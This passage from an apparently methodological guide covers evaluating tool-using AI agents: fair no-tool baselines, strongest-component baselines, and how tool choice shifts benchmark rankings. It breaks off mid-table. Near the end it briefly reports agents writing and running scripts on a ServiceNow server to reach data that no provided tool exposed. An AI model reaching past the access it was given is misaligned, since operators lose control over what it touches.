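Tools improved both models on all 14 specialised tasks. The best specialised systems with no language model scored 78% on predicting products and 42% on finding reactants, the same as the GPT-4o agent, so much of the agent's skill was in the tools. On the general questions, tools lowered five of the six scores. The exception was Claude's score on SciBench, where it often used Python for the calculations.

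A chemist helped classify the GPT-4o agent's mistakes. Tools caused over 99% of the errors on the specialised tasks, and faulty reasoning caused over 90% of those on MMLU-Chemistry. In one case, the agent used Python to correctly calculate the amounts of rubidium and bromine in a reaction, then drew the wrong conclusion about which would run out. Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the problem, but they did not test this.

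The losses on general questions are less certain than the gains on specialised tasks. MMLU-Chemistry has only 70 questions, so GPT-4o's drop of 9.5 points amounts to about seven questions. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Claude's score from 70.0% to 82.9% with tools, but only from 76.7% to 78.6% without tools. Claude then did better with tools, while GPT-4o still did better without them.

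### Building the baseline

1. Choose the kind of baseline that fits the question. To find out whether adding tools is worthwhile, use free-form reasoning. A run with calls disabled can be added to help explain a gain, but should not replace it.
2. Write several prompts, including a free-form one, a structured one and one with worked examples. Choose among them on questions outside the test set, and allow the tool-using configuration the same number of tries. Small changes matter here: when Ariel and colleagues reworded the sentence that asked for a final answer, the order of gains changed in 13% of pairs of models on GSM8K.
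3. Use the same reasoning effort, sampling temperature and output limit in both runs. If the model can think at length with tools, it should be able to do so without them.
4. Ask for the same answer format and mark both runs with the same program. Strict marking can reject a correct answer that is in the wrong format, which penalises whichever run has the less familiar instructions.
5. Run both sides yourself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models, warns against measuring one's own model carefully and then comparing it with a number from someone else's leaderboard.

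Evaluators can then check the finished baseline against the model's published no-tool result. A much lower score suggests that the set-up is lowering the model's performance. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu applied this check to seven popular papers about reinforcement learning. In most of them, the starting model scored well below its official or independently measured score, and in some cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model. They list answer formats, marking, temperature, output limits and missing examples as possible causes. The check works only if the published result comes from the same test set and a similar prompt. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own comparisons are between scores obtained without examples in the prompt and official scores obtained with them.

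Other signs of a weak baseline are visible in the model's answers:

- The answers contain invented search results or calculator output, which suggests that the prompt still refers to tools.
- Many answers stop at the output limit, or the marking program can't find a final answer in them.
- The model gives answers of a few words to problems that need several steps.
- The score changes by several points when the evaluator rewords the prompt slightly.

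## Accounting for expert models used as tools

A no-tool baseline measures what the main model can do alone, but some tools can also do the task without the model. The chemistry agent, for example, predicted reaction products far better than GPT-4o alone, but it only matched the best specialised system without a language model.

A system whose tools include expert models can beat a model without tools even if it does not use its tools especially well. One tool may already be able to do the task by itself, or the designers may have chosen different tools for each benchmark while the model without tools stayed the same.

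The check for a dominant component is the *strongest-component baseline*, which is the score of the best single model in the system when it runs alone on the same items. If the system contains models c₁ to cₖ, the gain from combining them is

S(system) − max[S(c₁), …, S(cₖ)]

If the combined system's score minus the highest score among its parts is positive, the combination did better than any of its parts. A positive gain over the main model doesn't establish this, because an expert model used as a tool may score higher than the main model.

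### How ViperGPT uses BLIP-2

The best-documented case is *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023), a system that answers questions about images by writing a short program for each question.

1. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, receives the question and a description of the functions it may use. It does not see the image.
2. Codex writes a Python function. For "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?", the program finds the muffins, finds the children and divides one count by the other.
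3. The Python interpreter runs the program. Some lines are ordinary Python, such as the division, and others call a trained model to examine the image.
4. The program returns the answer.

These functions rely on five trained models, which the researchers call modules. GLIP finds objects, X-VLM checks their properties, MiDaS estimates depth, GPT-3 supplies general knowledge, and BLIP-2 answers simple questions about the image. BLIP-2 is a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and outputs text. It can attempt the whole task by itself, so it is both a part of ViperGPT and an alternative to it.

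The combination can help. In one example, the image contains a toy bear, and the question is what the real version of the toy does in winter. BLIP-2 alone answered "ski". ViperGPT's program used BLIP-2 to identify the toy, then passed the reply to GPT-3, which answered "hibernate".

Surís and colleagues reported that ViperGPT scored 48.1% and BLIP-2 scored 44.7% on GQA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps. On OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, ViperGPT scored 51.9% and BLIP-2 scored 45.9%. But ViperGPT's modules changed between benchmarks. The researchers started with a set for locating objects, added BLIP-2 for GQA, and then added GPT-3 for OK-VQA.

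### What happened when the modules stayed the same

In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) gave ViperGPT the same full set of modules for every image benchmark. It then scored 0.8 points lower than BLIP-2 on average, whereas it had scored 8.7 points higher with modules selected for each task. They attribute the original gain to that selection.

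| Configuration | GQA | OK-VQA | Average gain over BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 41.9 | 40.8 | |
| ViperGPT, modules chosen for each benchmark | 48.1 | 51.9 | +8.7 |
| ViperGPT, same modules throughout | 44.0 | 37.2 | −0.8 |

The averages cover only these two benchmarks, and ViperGPT kept a small lead on one of them. The rows also come from different experiments. Surís and colleagues had released only the full prompt, so Khandelwal and colleagues could not rerun the version with selected modules and used its published scores instead. They reran BLIP-2 and got lower scores than those in the ViperGPT paper. Using the published BLIP-2 scores reduces the original gain from an average of 8.7 points to 4.7.

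When one team ran both systems, ViperGPT with a fixed set of modules had no average lead on these benchmarks. The study does not measure exactly how much of the original lead came from choosing the modules, because other differences between the two implementations of ViperGPT may also have contributed to the drop in its score.

ViperGPT did clearly beat BLIP-2 on the multiple-choice version of A-OKVQA, another test of outside knowledge, by 52.9% to 26.2%. But BLIP-2's score is suspiciously close to what guessing among four options would give, since an AI judge accepted 63.5% of its answers when it answered the questions freely. In the multiple-choice test, BLIP-2 had to pick the option it gave the highest probability, whereas ViperGPT could answer in its own words, and a language model then matched its answer to the nearest option. A fairer test would have matched BLIP-2's free answers in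 the same way.

Choosing modules to suit a task can be fair, since a customer with only one task would do the same. But Surís and colleagues present ViperGPT as a general system that unifies all tasks, and testing that claim requires using the same modules for every task.

### Components that can stand in for each other

Khandelwal and colleagues also ran ViperGPT without BLIP-2 and with BLIP-2 as its only module. They deleted the excluded modules' functions from the prompt, so Codex had to write its programs with the remaining ones. The table gives the percentage of free-form answers that the AI judge accepted.

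| Configuration | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 |
| ViperGPT, all modules | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 |

On average, ViperGPT kept 84% of its score without BLIP-2 and 95% with BLIP-2 as its only module. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the figures were 87% and 122%. Each pair adds up to far more than 100%, so the percentages can't be read as shares of the score. The modules overlap, and a modest drop after removing BLIP-2 shows that other modules can do much of what it does, even if BLIP-2 contributes a lot when it is present.

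The 95% figure also doesn't show that writing programs is useful. Khandelwal and colleagues note that, when BLIP-2 is the only module, the program often just passes the question to BLIP-2. On all four benchmarks in the table, BLIP-2 did better when it received the question directly. The 95% also uses the better of two prompts for each benchmark, a small instance of the selection that the study criticises. Using one of those prompts for every benchmark gives 92%.

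The 84% depends heavily on how answers are marked. Under the benchmarks' usual rules, which compare the wording of answers, removing BLIP-2 cut the OK-VQA score from 37.2% to 7.7%, and ViperGPT kept an average of only 44% of its score across the four benchmarks. Khandelwal and colleagues trust the AI judge more because it was right in 93% of the disagreements they inspected, but they did not inspect answers from the version without BLIP-2. The same model also answered general-knowledge queries inside ViperGPT, so it may have marked some of its own answers.

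*DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a more recent system, shows the opposite pattern, with components that contribute more together than separately. Three vision-language models answer a question about an image. Another model looks for disagreements and calls tools to settle them, and the three then discuss the results. Four of the tools are specialists, one each for locating named objects, detecting and counting objects, reading text and judging spatial relations. Three more tools use a general vision-language model, InternVL2.5, to describe the image, list the attributes of objects and reason about the scene.

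The December 2025 paper reports what happened on A-OKVQA when the researchers removed or replaced these tools.

| Tools available | Score |
|---|---|
| All seven | 68.9 |
| The four specialists only | 66.7 |
| InternVL2.5 in all seven roles | 66.0 |
| InternVL2.5 in its three usual roles only | 65.6 |
| No tool output | 65.7 |

InternVL2.5 in its usual roles added nothing by itself and the specialists added 1.0 point, but together they added 3.2, so the interaction is 2.3 points. Replacing the specialists with InternVL2.5 lowered the score by 2.9 points. This is better evidence of the specialists' skill than the effect of removing them, because the system still had a tool for every role. The test has 1,135 questions, so one point is about 11 questions, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

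Sivakumaran and colleagues also removed each tool separately. Without the tool that locates named objects, the score fell by 2.4 points, and without the object detector it did not change. The seven drops add up to 6.3 points, almost twice the loss from removing all the tool output at once, so an evaluator can't divide credit among components by adding up such drops.

DART's main comparisons do not include InternVL2.5 answering the questions alone, but they give two older designs, ViperGPT and Chameleon, the same expert tools as DART, along with newer language models. ViperGPT scored 49.9% on A-OKVQA, 19 points below DART. However, the language model that wrote ViperGPT's programs had no access to the image, whereas DART had three vision-language models to answer the questions. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 61.3% alone, so DART had a large advantage before it called any tools.

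### Chest X-ray agents and general models

Medical imaging is a natural place to use expert models as tools, because researchers have already trained many of them for narrow tasks. *MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) connects GPT-4o to several such models, including a classifier for 18 conditions, a report writer, a model that outlines anatomy, and CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays.

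On ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 multiple-choice questions that MedRAX's developers built from published cases, MedRAX scored 63.1% and GPT-4o without the tools scored 56.4%. Since MedRAX also runs on GPT-4o, the 6.7-point gap is a fair estimate of how much the tools and harness together added. CheXagent alone scored only 39.5%, so it can't explain the result. Results on the older CheXbench are less favourable.

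| Configuration | Rad-ReStruct | SLAKE | Fine-grained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 53.9 | 85.4 | 51.1 |
| CheXagent alone | 57.1 | 78.1 | 59.0 |
| MedRAX | 68.7 | 82.9 | 52.6 |

MedRAX has the best overall score on CheXbench, but it beats both of these components on only one of the benchmark's three parts. On fine-grained reasoning, where guessing would score 50%, it scored 6.4 points below a model it could have consulted. A good tool is evidently not enough if the main model doesn't rely on it in the right cases. Fallahpour and colleagues acknowledge that MedRAX sometimes struggles when its tools disagree.

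The researchers also compared MedRAX with another general model, Llama-3.2-90B, which scored 57.9% on ChestAgentBench, 5.2 points below MedRAX. Llama had no access to the classifier or any other tool, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4o would do better than Llama if both had the tools. The researchers did not report results with individual tools removed, so it is also unknown which tools produced the gain.

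In *X-Ragent*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (October 2026) trained the small vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to use X-ray tools. They list its score of 71.7% on ChestAgentBench beside the same 56.4% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figures match the MedRAX table in every category, so they probably come from there. This compares a newly trained agent with tools to an old general model that had neither the tools nor the training.

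The comparison of training stages is more informative. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.1% initially, 67.4% after training without tools, and 71.7% with both training and tools. When training is added first, it contributes 12.3 points and the tools contribute 4.3.

When the agent looks up medical knowledge about a condition, the reply comes from Qwen3.5-27B, a model with more than three times as many parameters as the agent's own. An even larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, generated the reasoning examples used in training. Wang and colleagues emphasise that an 8-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger ones, but their main results don't include scores for either of these two models.

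Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide a much better set of component baselines in *Mind the Tool Failures*. Their agent decides whether an X-ray shows a particular condition and can consult six specialist models. They ran each specialist model alone on six test sets and also tried simple ways of combining them.

| Configuration | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agent with six tools | 0.822 |
| Majority vote of the tools, with ties counted as "no" | 0.776 |
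| Best tool for each test set, chosen afterwards | 0.768 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without the tools | 0.750 |
| CheXzero, the best single tool on average | 0.747 |
| Majority vote of the tools, with ties counted as "yes" | 0.709 |

The 0.768 is the average of the highest tool score on each test set. The agent beats all of these baselines, which is good evidence that it does more than repeat its best tool. The size of its lead depends on the baseline: it is 7.5 points over CheXzero and 4.6 over the better majority vote. Changing how the vote treats ties alone changes the majority-vote score by 6.7 points.

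The agent also added almost nothing on the MIMIC-CXR test set, which is not visible in the average. CheXagent alone had an accuracy of 0.808 there, and the full agent had 0.810. When the agent was limited to one tool, its accuracy was 0.816.

Gan and colleagues did not give Gemini the six specialist models, so the agent's 7.2-point lead over Gemini has the same limitation as MedRAX's lead over Llama, even though the study's component baselines are better. With the tools, Gemini might have scored above or below the agent, and only another run could show which.

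### Tools that carry their author's ability

A tool can also contain a model's skill even when no model runs inside it. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate websites, either by clicking and typing or by calling tools that perform a whole sequence of actions, such as a search. In WALT, one of the frameworks tested, the tools had been written in advance by GPT-5-mini. The table gives the percentage of tasks that five models completed on two benchmarks.

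| Model | WebArena, no tools | WebArena, with tools | VisualWebArena, no tools | VisualWebArena, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 47.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 43.9 | 44.7 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 38.5 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4 | 28.6 | 23.9 | 31.0 |

The three models that were weaker than GPT-5-mini without tools gained on both benchmarks. GPT-5-mini had mixed results with its own tools, and GPT-5 did slightly worse on both. Grok's gain of 0.8 points on VisualWebArena is small, but the pattern also appeared in a second framework, SkillWeaver, where the tools came from GPT-4o and only GPT-5-nano gained on both benchmarks.

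Lou and colleagues then varied which model wrote the tools. In WALT, on WebArena's Reddit site, GPT-5-nano completed 17.5% of tasks without tools, 24.6% with tools written by GPT-4o, 27.2% with tools by GPT-5-mini and 29.8% with tools by GPT-5. GPT-5-mini completed 38.6% without tools, 33.3% with tools it wrote itself and 43.0% with tools by GPT-5. They conclude that the tools transfer ability from a stronger model to a weaker one. This part of the study covered only one site per framework because generating tools is expensive.

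Despite this effect, strong models may still benefit from tools. All five models improved with the human-written tools in a third framework, Hybrid-Agent. GPT-5's score on WebArena rose from 36.5% to 49.9%. That is still below the 52.9% it achieved in WALT without tools, so part of the gain may reflect Hybrid-Agent's weaker starting point.

A reader who sees only "GPT-5-nano with browser tools" would not know that GPT-5-mini had already worked out how to use the sites. A comparison with another small model is fair only if that model has the same tools.

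### Checking a system that contains expert models

Models can affect a score from several places, and some of them have finished their work before the test begins.

| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-4o in MedRAX |
| Expert model called as a tool | CheXagent in MedRAX |
| Knowledge source | Qwen3.5-27B in X-Ragent |
| Author of the tools | GPT-5-mini in WALT |
| Author of training examples | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in X-Ragent |
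| Model that chooses the final answer | Ovis2, a vision-language model, in DART |

1. **List every model.** Record its version and role, including any that wrote tools or training data. If one model fills several roles, as InternVL2.5 does in DART, list them all.

2. **Run the strongest component alone.** Nobody knows in advance which one that is, and it can differ between test sets, so run every component that can attempt the task. Use the same items and marking as for the full system. If a component returns a probability, choose the cut-off for "yes" on separate data. A simple vote is also worth including when several components do the same job.

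A weak component can have high accuracy. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, found that InternVL2.5-8B got 71.2% on a test of surgical safety by always giving the most common score for each criterion, though its agreement with the correct scores was no better than chance. Evaluations should report the component's accuracy beside the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

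3. **Give the rival the same components.** If the claim is that one main model uses tools better than another, both need access to the same expert models through the same harness. Also run the rival without them to find out what they add. If a rival can't call tools, the evaluator can put the tools' output in its prompt, but should report this as a different configuration because the rival no longer decides which tools to use.

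4. **Remove or swap components one at a time.** The method affects what the result means. Khandelwal and colleagues deleted functions from the prompt, which let ViperGPT find another way to answer. Surís and colleagues kept each program as it was and replaced a module's output with an uninformative default, for example by making the object finder return the whole image. This measures how much the existing program relied on the module. Swapping a specialist for a general model, as in DART, measures the value of its special skill. Remove groups of similar components as well, since any one of them may be able to cover for another. A count of correct answers can also hide changes in which questions the system solves, which requires a comparison of solved sets.

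5. **Fix one selection for all tasks.** Choose it on questions outside the test sets, and keep it even if another selection later turns out better on one benchmark. In the results from Gan and colleagues, picking the best single tool for each test set afterwards raises the average from 0.747 to 0.768 without improving any model. If the system is meant for only one task, its designers can choose components for that task, but the rival should get the same opportunity to adapt.

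## Fixing the tool set

Comparing models on equal terms means giving them the same tools, and the choice of tools can determine which model scores highest. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, gave four models the same 729 tasks, such as creating an incident report or ordering a tablet, on three business platforms. Each model attempted the tasks once with a terminal, where it could run any command, once with a web browser, and once with a catalogue of ready-made tools for the platform. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

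| Model | Terminal | Browser | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.5 | 68.9 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.5 | 73.4 | 38.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 32.9 |

Gemini leads GPT-5.4 by 4.0 points with the terminal and trails it by 4.5 with the browser. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so either gap could be partly due to chance, but the 8.5-point swing is harder to attribute to chance. All the scores with the catalogue are far lower, mainly because of the catalogue itself.

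### How benchmarks provide tools

Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiVerse*, compare their own benchmark with 33 others, which they sort into four groups.

| Group | Number | What the agent gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools provided | 4 | Whatever its developers bring | GAIA, BrowseComp, GDPval |
| Computer use, coding and web | 9 | Mostly general controls, such as a terminal or a mouse and keyboard | Terminal-Bench, WebArena |
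| Live services | 5 | Tools connected to real services, which change over time | MCP-Atlas, ToolBench |
| Simulated services | 15 | Tools connected to imitations of services | AppWorld, BFCL |

Evaluators record how many tools an agent sees during a single task, which can be very different from the total. BFCL v4, which tests whether models call functions correctly, contains 3,417 different functions, but a model starts a typical test case with three. MCP-Atlas has 220 tools and supplies about 15 per task. The total is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to choose the right tool.

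When entrants bring their own tools, the benchmark consists only of tasks and a way to score them. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. GDPval has 1,320 pieces of professional work, and it ran models with the tools of their own products, such as web search and file creation. Letting entrants choose their tools suits buyers, and nobody has to maintain a catalogue of tools, but the resulting leaderboard compares complete systems. GAIA doesn't require entrants to use the same tools, but a team can still use it to compare models by running all of them with the same browser and interpreter.

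Another option is to give every model a single general tool. SWE-bench does this with mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about a hundred lines of Python whose only tool is bash, the usual Linux command line. The harness runs each command in a new process, so a change of folder doesn't carry over to the next command. The model has to search and edit files with ordinary commands such as grep and sed. This leaves few design choices that could favour one model, and other researchers can easily copy the set-up.

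A terminal is also useful for much more than coding. When Sonnet 4.6 worked on ServiceNow, a platform for IT support, 97.3% of its commands were requests to the platform's programming interface (API). A terminal would also work on any other platform with an API.

General tools still aren't neutral. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, a feature that depends on browser cookies. On the ten tasks that involved it, the four models averaged 95% with a browser and 0% with a terminal. The gap between models also varies with the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, by 43.9 points with the browser, 31.4 with the terminal and 13.7 with the catalogue. The last gap is small partly because the catalogue limited both models.

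"Bash only", like "Python", does not fully describe a tool set, because what the model can do with bash depends on which programs, passwords and keys the computer has and which websites it can reach.

### Giving everyone the same catalogue

MultiVerse, for example, offers a shared catalogue of 809 tools for using imitations of 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and the payment company Stripe. In one task, a user wants to reply to her husband's email and suggest a different time for dinner. The agent has to find the email, ask what time she prefers, send the reply and then text him to check his inbox.

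The annotators wrote each task around several randomly drawn services. Any services the task turned out not to need stayed connected as distractors. Across the 396 public tasks, an agent has access to a median of 148.5 tools in six services, and a maximum of 324 tools in nine. The reference solutions have a median of 17 tool calls. Requests often don't mention all the services involved, so the agent has to work out where to look. Supplying only three functions per question, as some benchmarks do, removes most of that search.

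The main drawback of this approach is that someone has to build the catalogue, which is always incomplete. MultiVerse's version of Google Docs supports 5 of the 40 kinds of edit in the real API, and its version of Google Sheets supports 4 of 69. Yang and colleagues avoided impossible tasks by having annotators write tasks that needed only the supported operations. They compared only their version of Google Calendar with live accounts. A good score therefore shows that an agent can use the documented interfaces, but the agent may do worse when a real service is slow or behaves in undocumented ways.

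Harnesses can present even a shared tool catalogue to models in different ways. Yang and colleagues ran their models in five harnesses. Four put every available tool in the model's context, while the fifth, OpenClaw, makes the model search for them. A comparison between OpenClaw and another harness therefore includes the effect of that search.

In *VTC-Bench*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 680 questions about images. They ran the models without tools and with two forms of tools: Python code for processing the images, and a set of separate named tools. The named tools were 32 operations from the image-processing library OpenCV, such as rotating an image or finding edges.

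| Model | No tools | Writing code | Named tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0 | 44.6 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1 | 36.0 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 36.3 | 33.7 | 34.9 |

GPT-5.2 trails Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 2 points without tools. It leads by more than 8 points when both write code and by less than 1 when both have named tools. Reporting only that both models "had OpenCV" would omit the form of the tools, which accounts for most of the lead. Qwen's scores fall with either form, so a comparison without tools would favor it most. Small gaps in Zhu and colleagues' full results need caution, because 2 points is only about 14 questions and they used a different framework for some models that were poor at calling tools.

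### Browser, tool search or exactly the right tools

When a tool catalogue is too large to fit in a model's context, designers have to let the model search for tools or choose some for it. Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *TheMCPCompany*, measured the effect of this choice. They started with 175 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company with its own services for code, chat, files and project management. They then built tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside programs. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools through this protocol.

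Six models attempted the tasks in the coding agent OpenHands under three conditions:

- Browser: the model used the services through a text-based web browser.
- Tool search: the model could search 18,505 tools by writing a short query. A search program compared the query with the tools' specifications and returned the closest matches, which the model could then call. Almost 17,000 of the tools were for Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, which had its own separate tasks.
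- Exact tools: the model received a small set that the researchers had selected by hand as sufficient for the task.

The score in the next table gives half its weight to partial progress and half to finishing the task. The costs are averages per task.

| Model | Browser | Tool search | Exact tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2 ($2.20) | 52.3 ($0.85) | 54.5 ($0.66) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.1 ($5.02) | 48.8 ($2.75) | 56.4 ($2.13) |
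| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.2 ($14.58) | 48.7 ($7.29) | 57.3 ($7.17) |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.4 ($0.41) | 32.1 ($0.26) | 49.3 ($0.17) |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.7 ($1.72) | 37.1 ($0.75) | 46.8 ($0.56) |
| o3 | 30.5 ($1.17) | 45.4 ($0.83) | 50.6 ($0.65) |

Compared with the browser, tool search raised the average score by 5.4 points and exact tools by 13.8. Both also cost less for every model, because a tool returns only the requested information, whereas the browser returns whole pages.

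The ranking changed too. GPT-5 came first with the browser and with tool search, but third with exact tools. GPT-5-mini was about 17 points behind GPT-5 with the browser, 20 behind with tool search, and only 5 behind with exact tools. The best and worst models were about 20 points apart in the first two conditions and 10.5 in the third. If finding the right tool is part of the job, a test that hands over the exact tools will make weaker models look closer to the best ones than they are. (The position of Opus is less certain, because the researchers had to turn off its extended reasoning to run it in OpenHands.)

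Supplying exactly the tools a task needs is useful for a narrower purpose. If a model still fails, the cause can't be that it didn't find the right tool. But a list of four tools also reveals a good deal about the intended solution. Two other benchmarks come close to this design. MCP-Universe's main test supplies only the servers relevant to each task, and UltraTool supplies a separate list of tools for each task.

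A model can do worse with tool search than with exact tools even when its searches succeed. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that this was often the case in tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with exact tools but not with search. In half of these failures, the model found the correct tools but ignored part of the instructions, for example by deleting only some of the repositories when the task was to delete all of them. In another third, it found a tool that looked relevant and changed its plan to fit that tool. The researchers suspect that the longer context made instructions harder to follow, but they did not test this. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found on VTC-Bench that naming the correct tools in the prompt brought only limited gains for the three models they tested.

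Selecting tools automatically from the task description before the run works badly on realistic tasks. For example, backing up a storage account may require a tool for assigning roles, which the description wouldn't normally mention. When Esfandiarpoor and colleagues used task descriptions as search queries, the top 20 results contained only 16.2% of the necessary tools. GPT-4.1 found 44.9% of them when it wrote its own queries as it worked, and it retrieved fewer than 14 tools on average.

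### When a different toolbox changes the answer

The quality and range of the tools can determine whether they help at all. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (Dang, Dao and Jiang, 2026) introduces a toolbox called OpenTools and compares it with the one from an earlier system, OctoTools. The 15 benchmarks covered images, mathematics, science, medicine and GAIA's text-only questions. Each comparison kept the model and the agent's decision-making the same and changed only the toolbox.

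GPT-5-mini averaged 73.5% without tools. The next table gives its average with each toolbox.

| Agent | OctoTools toolbox | OpenTools toolbox |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls | 74.2 | 78.1 |
| OctoTools agent, which plans and then executes | 71.1 | 75.8 |
| A team of specialised agents | 71.7 | 75.2 |

Two of the three agents did worse than the model without tools when they used the older toolbox, but all three did better than it with the newer one. A researcher who had tested only the OctoTools agent with its own toolbox could have concluded that GPT-5-mini doesn't benefit from tools, even though the result depended on which tools it had.

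The averages also hide how unevenly the gains were spread across benchmarks. On GAIA, the OctoTools agent with the new toolbox scored 53.5%, compared with 21.4% for the bare model. On the other 14 benchmarks, the agent averaged 77.4% and the bare model 77.2%. The team of agents averaged 75.8% on those 14, below the bare model. So most of the benefit for these two agents came from GAIA, the one benchmark that requires looking things up.

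Dang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better tools, but the experiment doesn't separate the tools' quality from their number. The old toolbox has 13 tools and the new one has 42, including solvers for particular kinds of puzzle, such as mazes. ReAct's largest gain with GPT-5-mini, from 71.7% to 85.2%, was on a set of algorithmic puzzles. The researchers also chose a subset of the new tools for each benchmark, which raises the same concern as choosing ViperGPT's modules for each benchmark. For the old toolbox, they used the subsets that worked best in the OctoTools paper. A cleaner test of quality would compare two toolboxes that cover the same 13 jobs.

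### Checking that every task is possible

TheMCPCompany and the study by Bechard and colleagues seem to disagree. In TheMCPCompany, when the model had the right task-specific tools, they beat the browser by an average of 13.8 points. In the study by Bechard and colleagues, the browser beat the catalogue on the business platforms by 32 to 41 points, depending on the model.

A likely reason is how the researchers obtained their tools. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues converted the full APIs of the services where they could, added missing tools by hand, and checked that the tools were sufficient for every task. Bechard and colleagues deliberately used popular MCP servers unmodified, to see how such agents perform in practice. The ServiceNow server had 83 tools but lacked others, such as tools for ordering from the catalogue, reading a dashboard chart or acting as another user. As a result, 210 of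 the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed an operation that no tool provided. Giving every model this server would have treated them equally, but most of the tasks would have tested the server rather than the models.

Bechard and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores using only the task types possible with the terminal, the browser and the catalogue. The table shows the results for Sonnet 4.6.

| Platform | Tools in the catalogue | Possible tasks | Catalogue: all tasks | Catalogue: possible tasks | Terminal: all tasks | Terminal: possible tasks |
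|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 120 of 330 | 11.5 | 24.2 | 73.6 | 75.8 |
| GitLab (software projects) | 81 | 127 of 192 | 45.2 | 66.9 | 76.5 | 80.2 |
| ERPNext (business records) | 7 | 197 of 207 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 67.6 | 66.0 |
| All three | 171 | 444 of 729 | 32.9 | 51.6 | 72.7 | 72.7 |

On ServiceNow, the score of the agent with the catalogue rose from 11.5% to 24.2% but still trailed that of the agent with the terminal by 51.6 points. Across all three platforms, the gap fell from 39.8 points to 21.1, so impossible tasks accounted for almost half of it.

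Much of the remainder seems to come from tools that exist but are too limited. A tool for creating an incident may accept only a few fields when the platform's own API accepts dozens, so tasks that need any of the others are still impossible. Bechard and colleagues judged whether tasks were possible by their type, so they would have missed such cases. To test this explanation, they replaced the catalogue with one tool that could send any request to the platform's API. Sonnet 4.6 then completed 73.5% of all 729 tasks, slightly more than with the terminal, at about a quarter of the cost. The seven general tools for ERPNext also did much better than the 83 narrow ones for ServiceNow, although the platforms and tasks differ.

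The check can also class a task as impossible when an agent can complete it. The percentages imply that the agent completed 38 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. Only 29 of those were among the 120 tasks the check had classed as possible, so the other nine must have been classed as impossible. Agents sometimes find a way around a missing tool. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, a tool-using agent created and ran a script on the server to reach data that no tool exposed.

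Anyone with the tasks and the list of tools can repeat this check, preferably before seeing any scores:

1. Write down the operations that each task requires, including the fields it has to read or change. A reference solution is the easiest place to find them.
2. Get the list of tools that the model will actually see. The server's documentation may be misleading, because some servers turn off groups of tools by default. The GitLab server had tools for project milestones, but they were off in the standard configuration that Bechard and colleagues used.
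3. Match every operation and field to a tool. Do this separately for each contestant if their tool sets differ.
4. Test the result by completing each task with only those tools. Yang and colleagues replayed a reference solution for every MultiVerse task and required it to pass all the automatic checks. This is stronger evidence than matching names on a list, and it also catches broken tools and faulty marking.
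5. Calculate every contestant's score on all the tasks and again on those that are possible for everyone. Both scores need the same subset for all contestants, because removing tasks changes the difficulty. On ServiceNow, Sonnet's score with the browser fell from 72.4% to 66.7% on the smaller set.
6. Look at any "impossible" tasks that a contestant completed. Each one reveals either an error in the check or an unexpected route to the answer.

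How to treat impossible tasks depends on what the evaluation is for. Someone choosing a product should count them as failures, since a missing tool would be a problem for the user. In a comparison of models, the evaluator should either supply the missing tools or leave those tasks out. If no model ever completes a task, its tools and marking are worth checking, though a high failure rate alone doesn't prove that a task is impossible. In MultiVerse, 394 of the 396 public tasks had at least one successful run.

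### What to freeze and publish

The tools can change between models' runs even after the evaluator has chosen them. A tool set is fixed only if someone else could rebuild it and get the same response to the same call. The table lists what this requires.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
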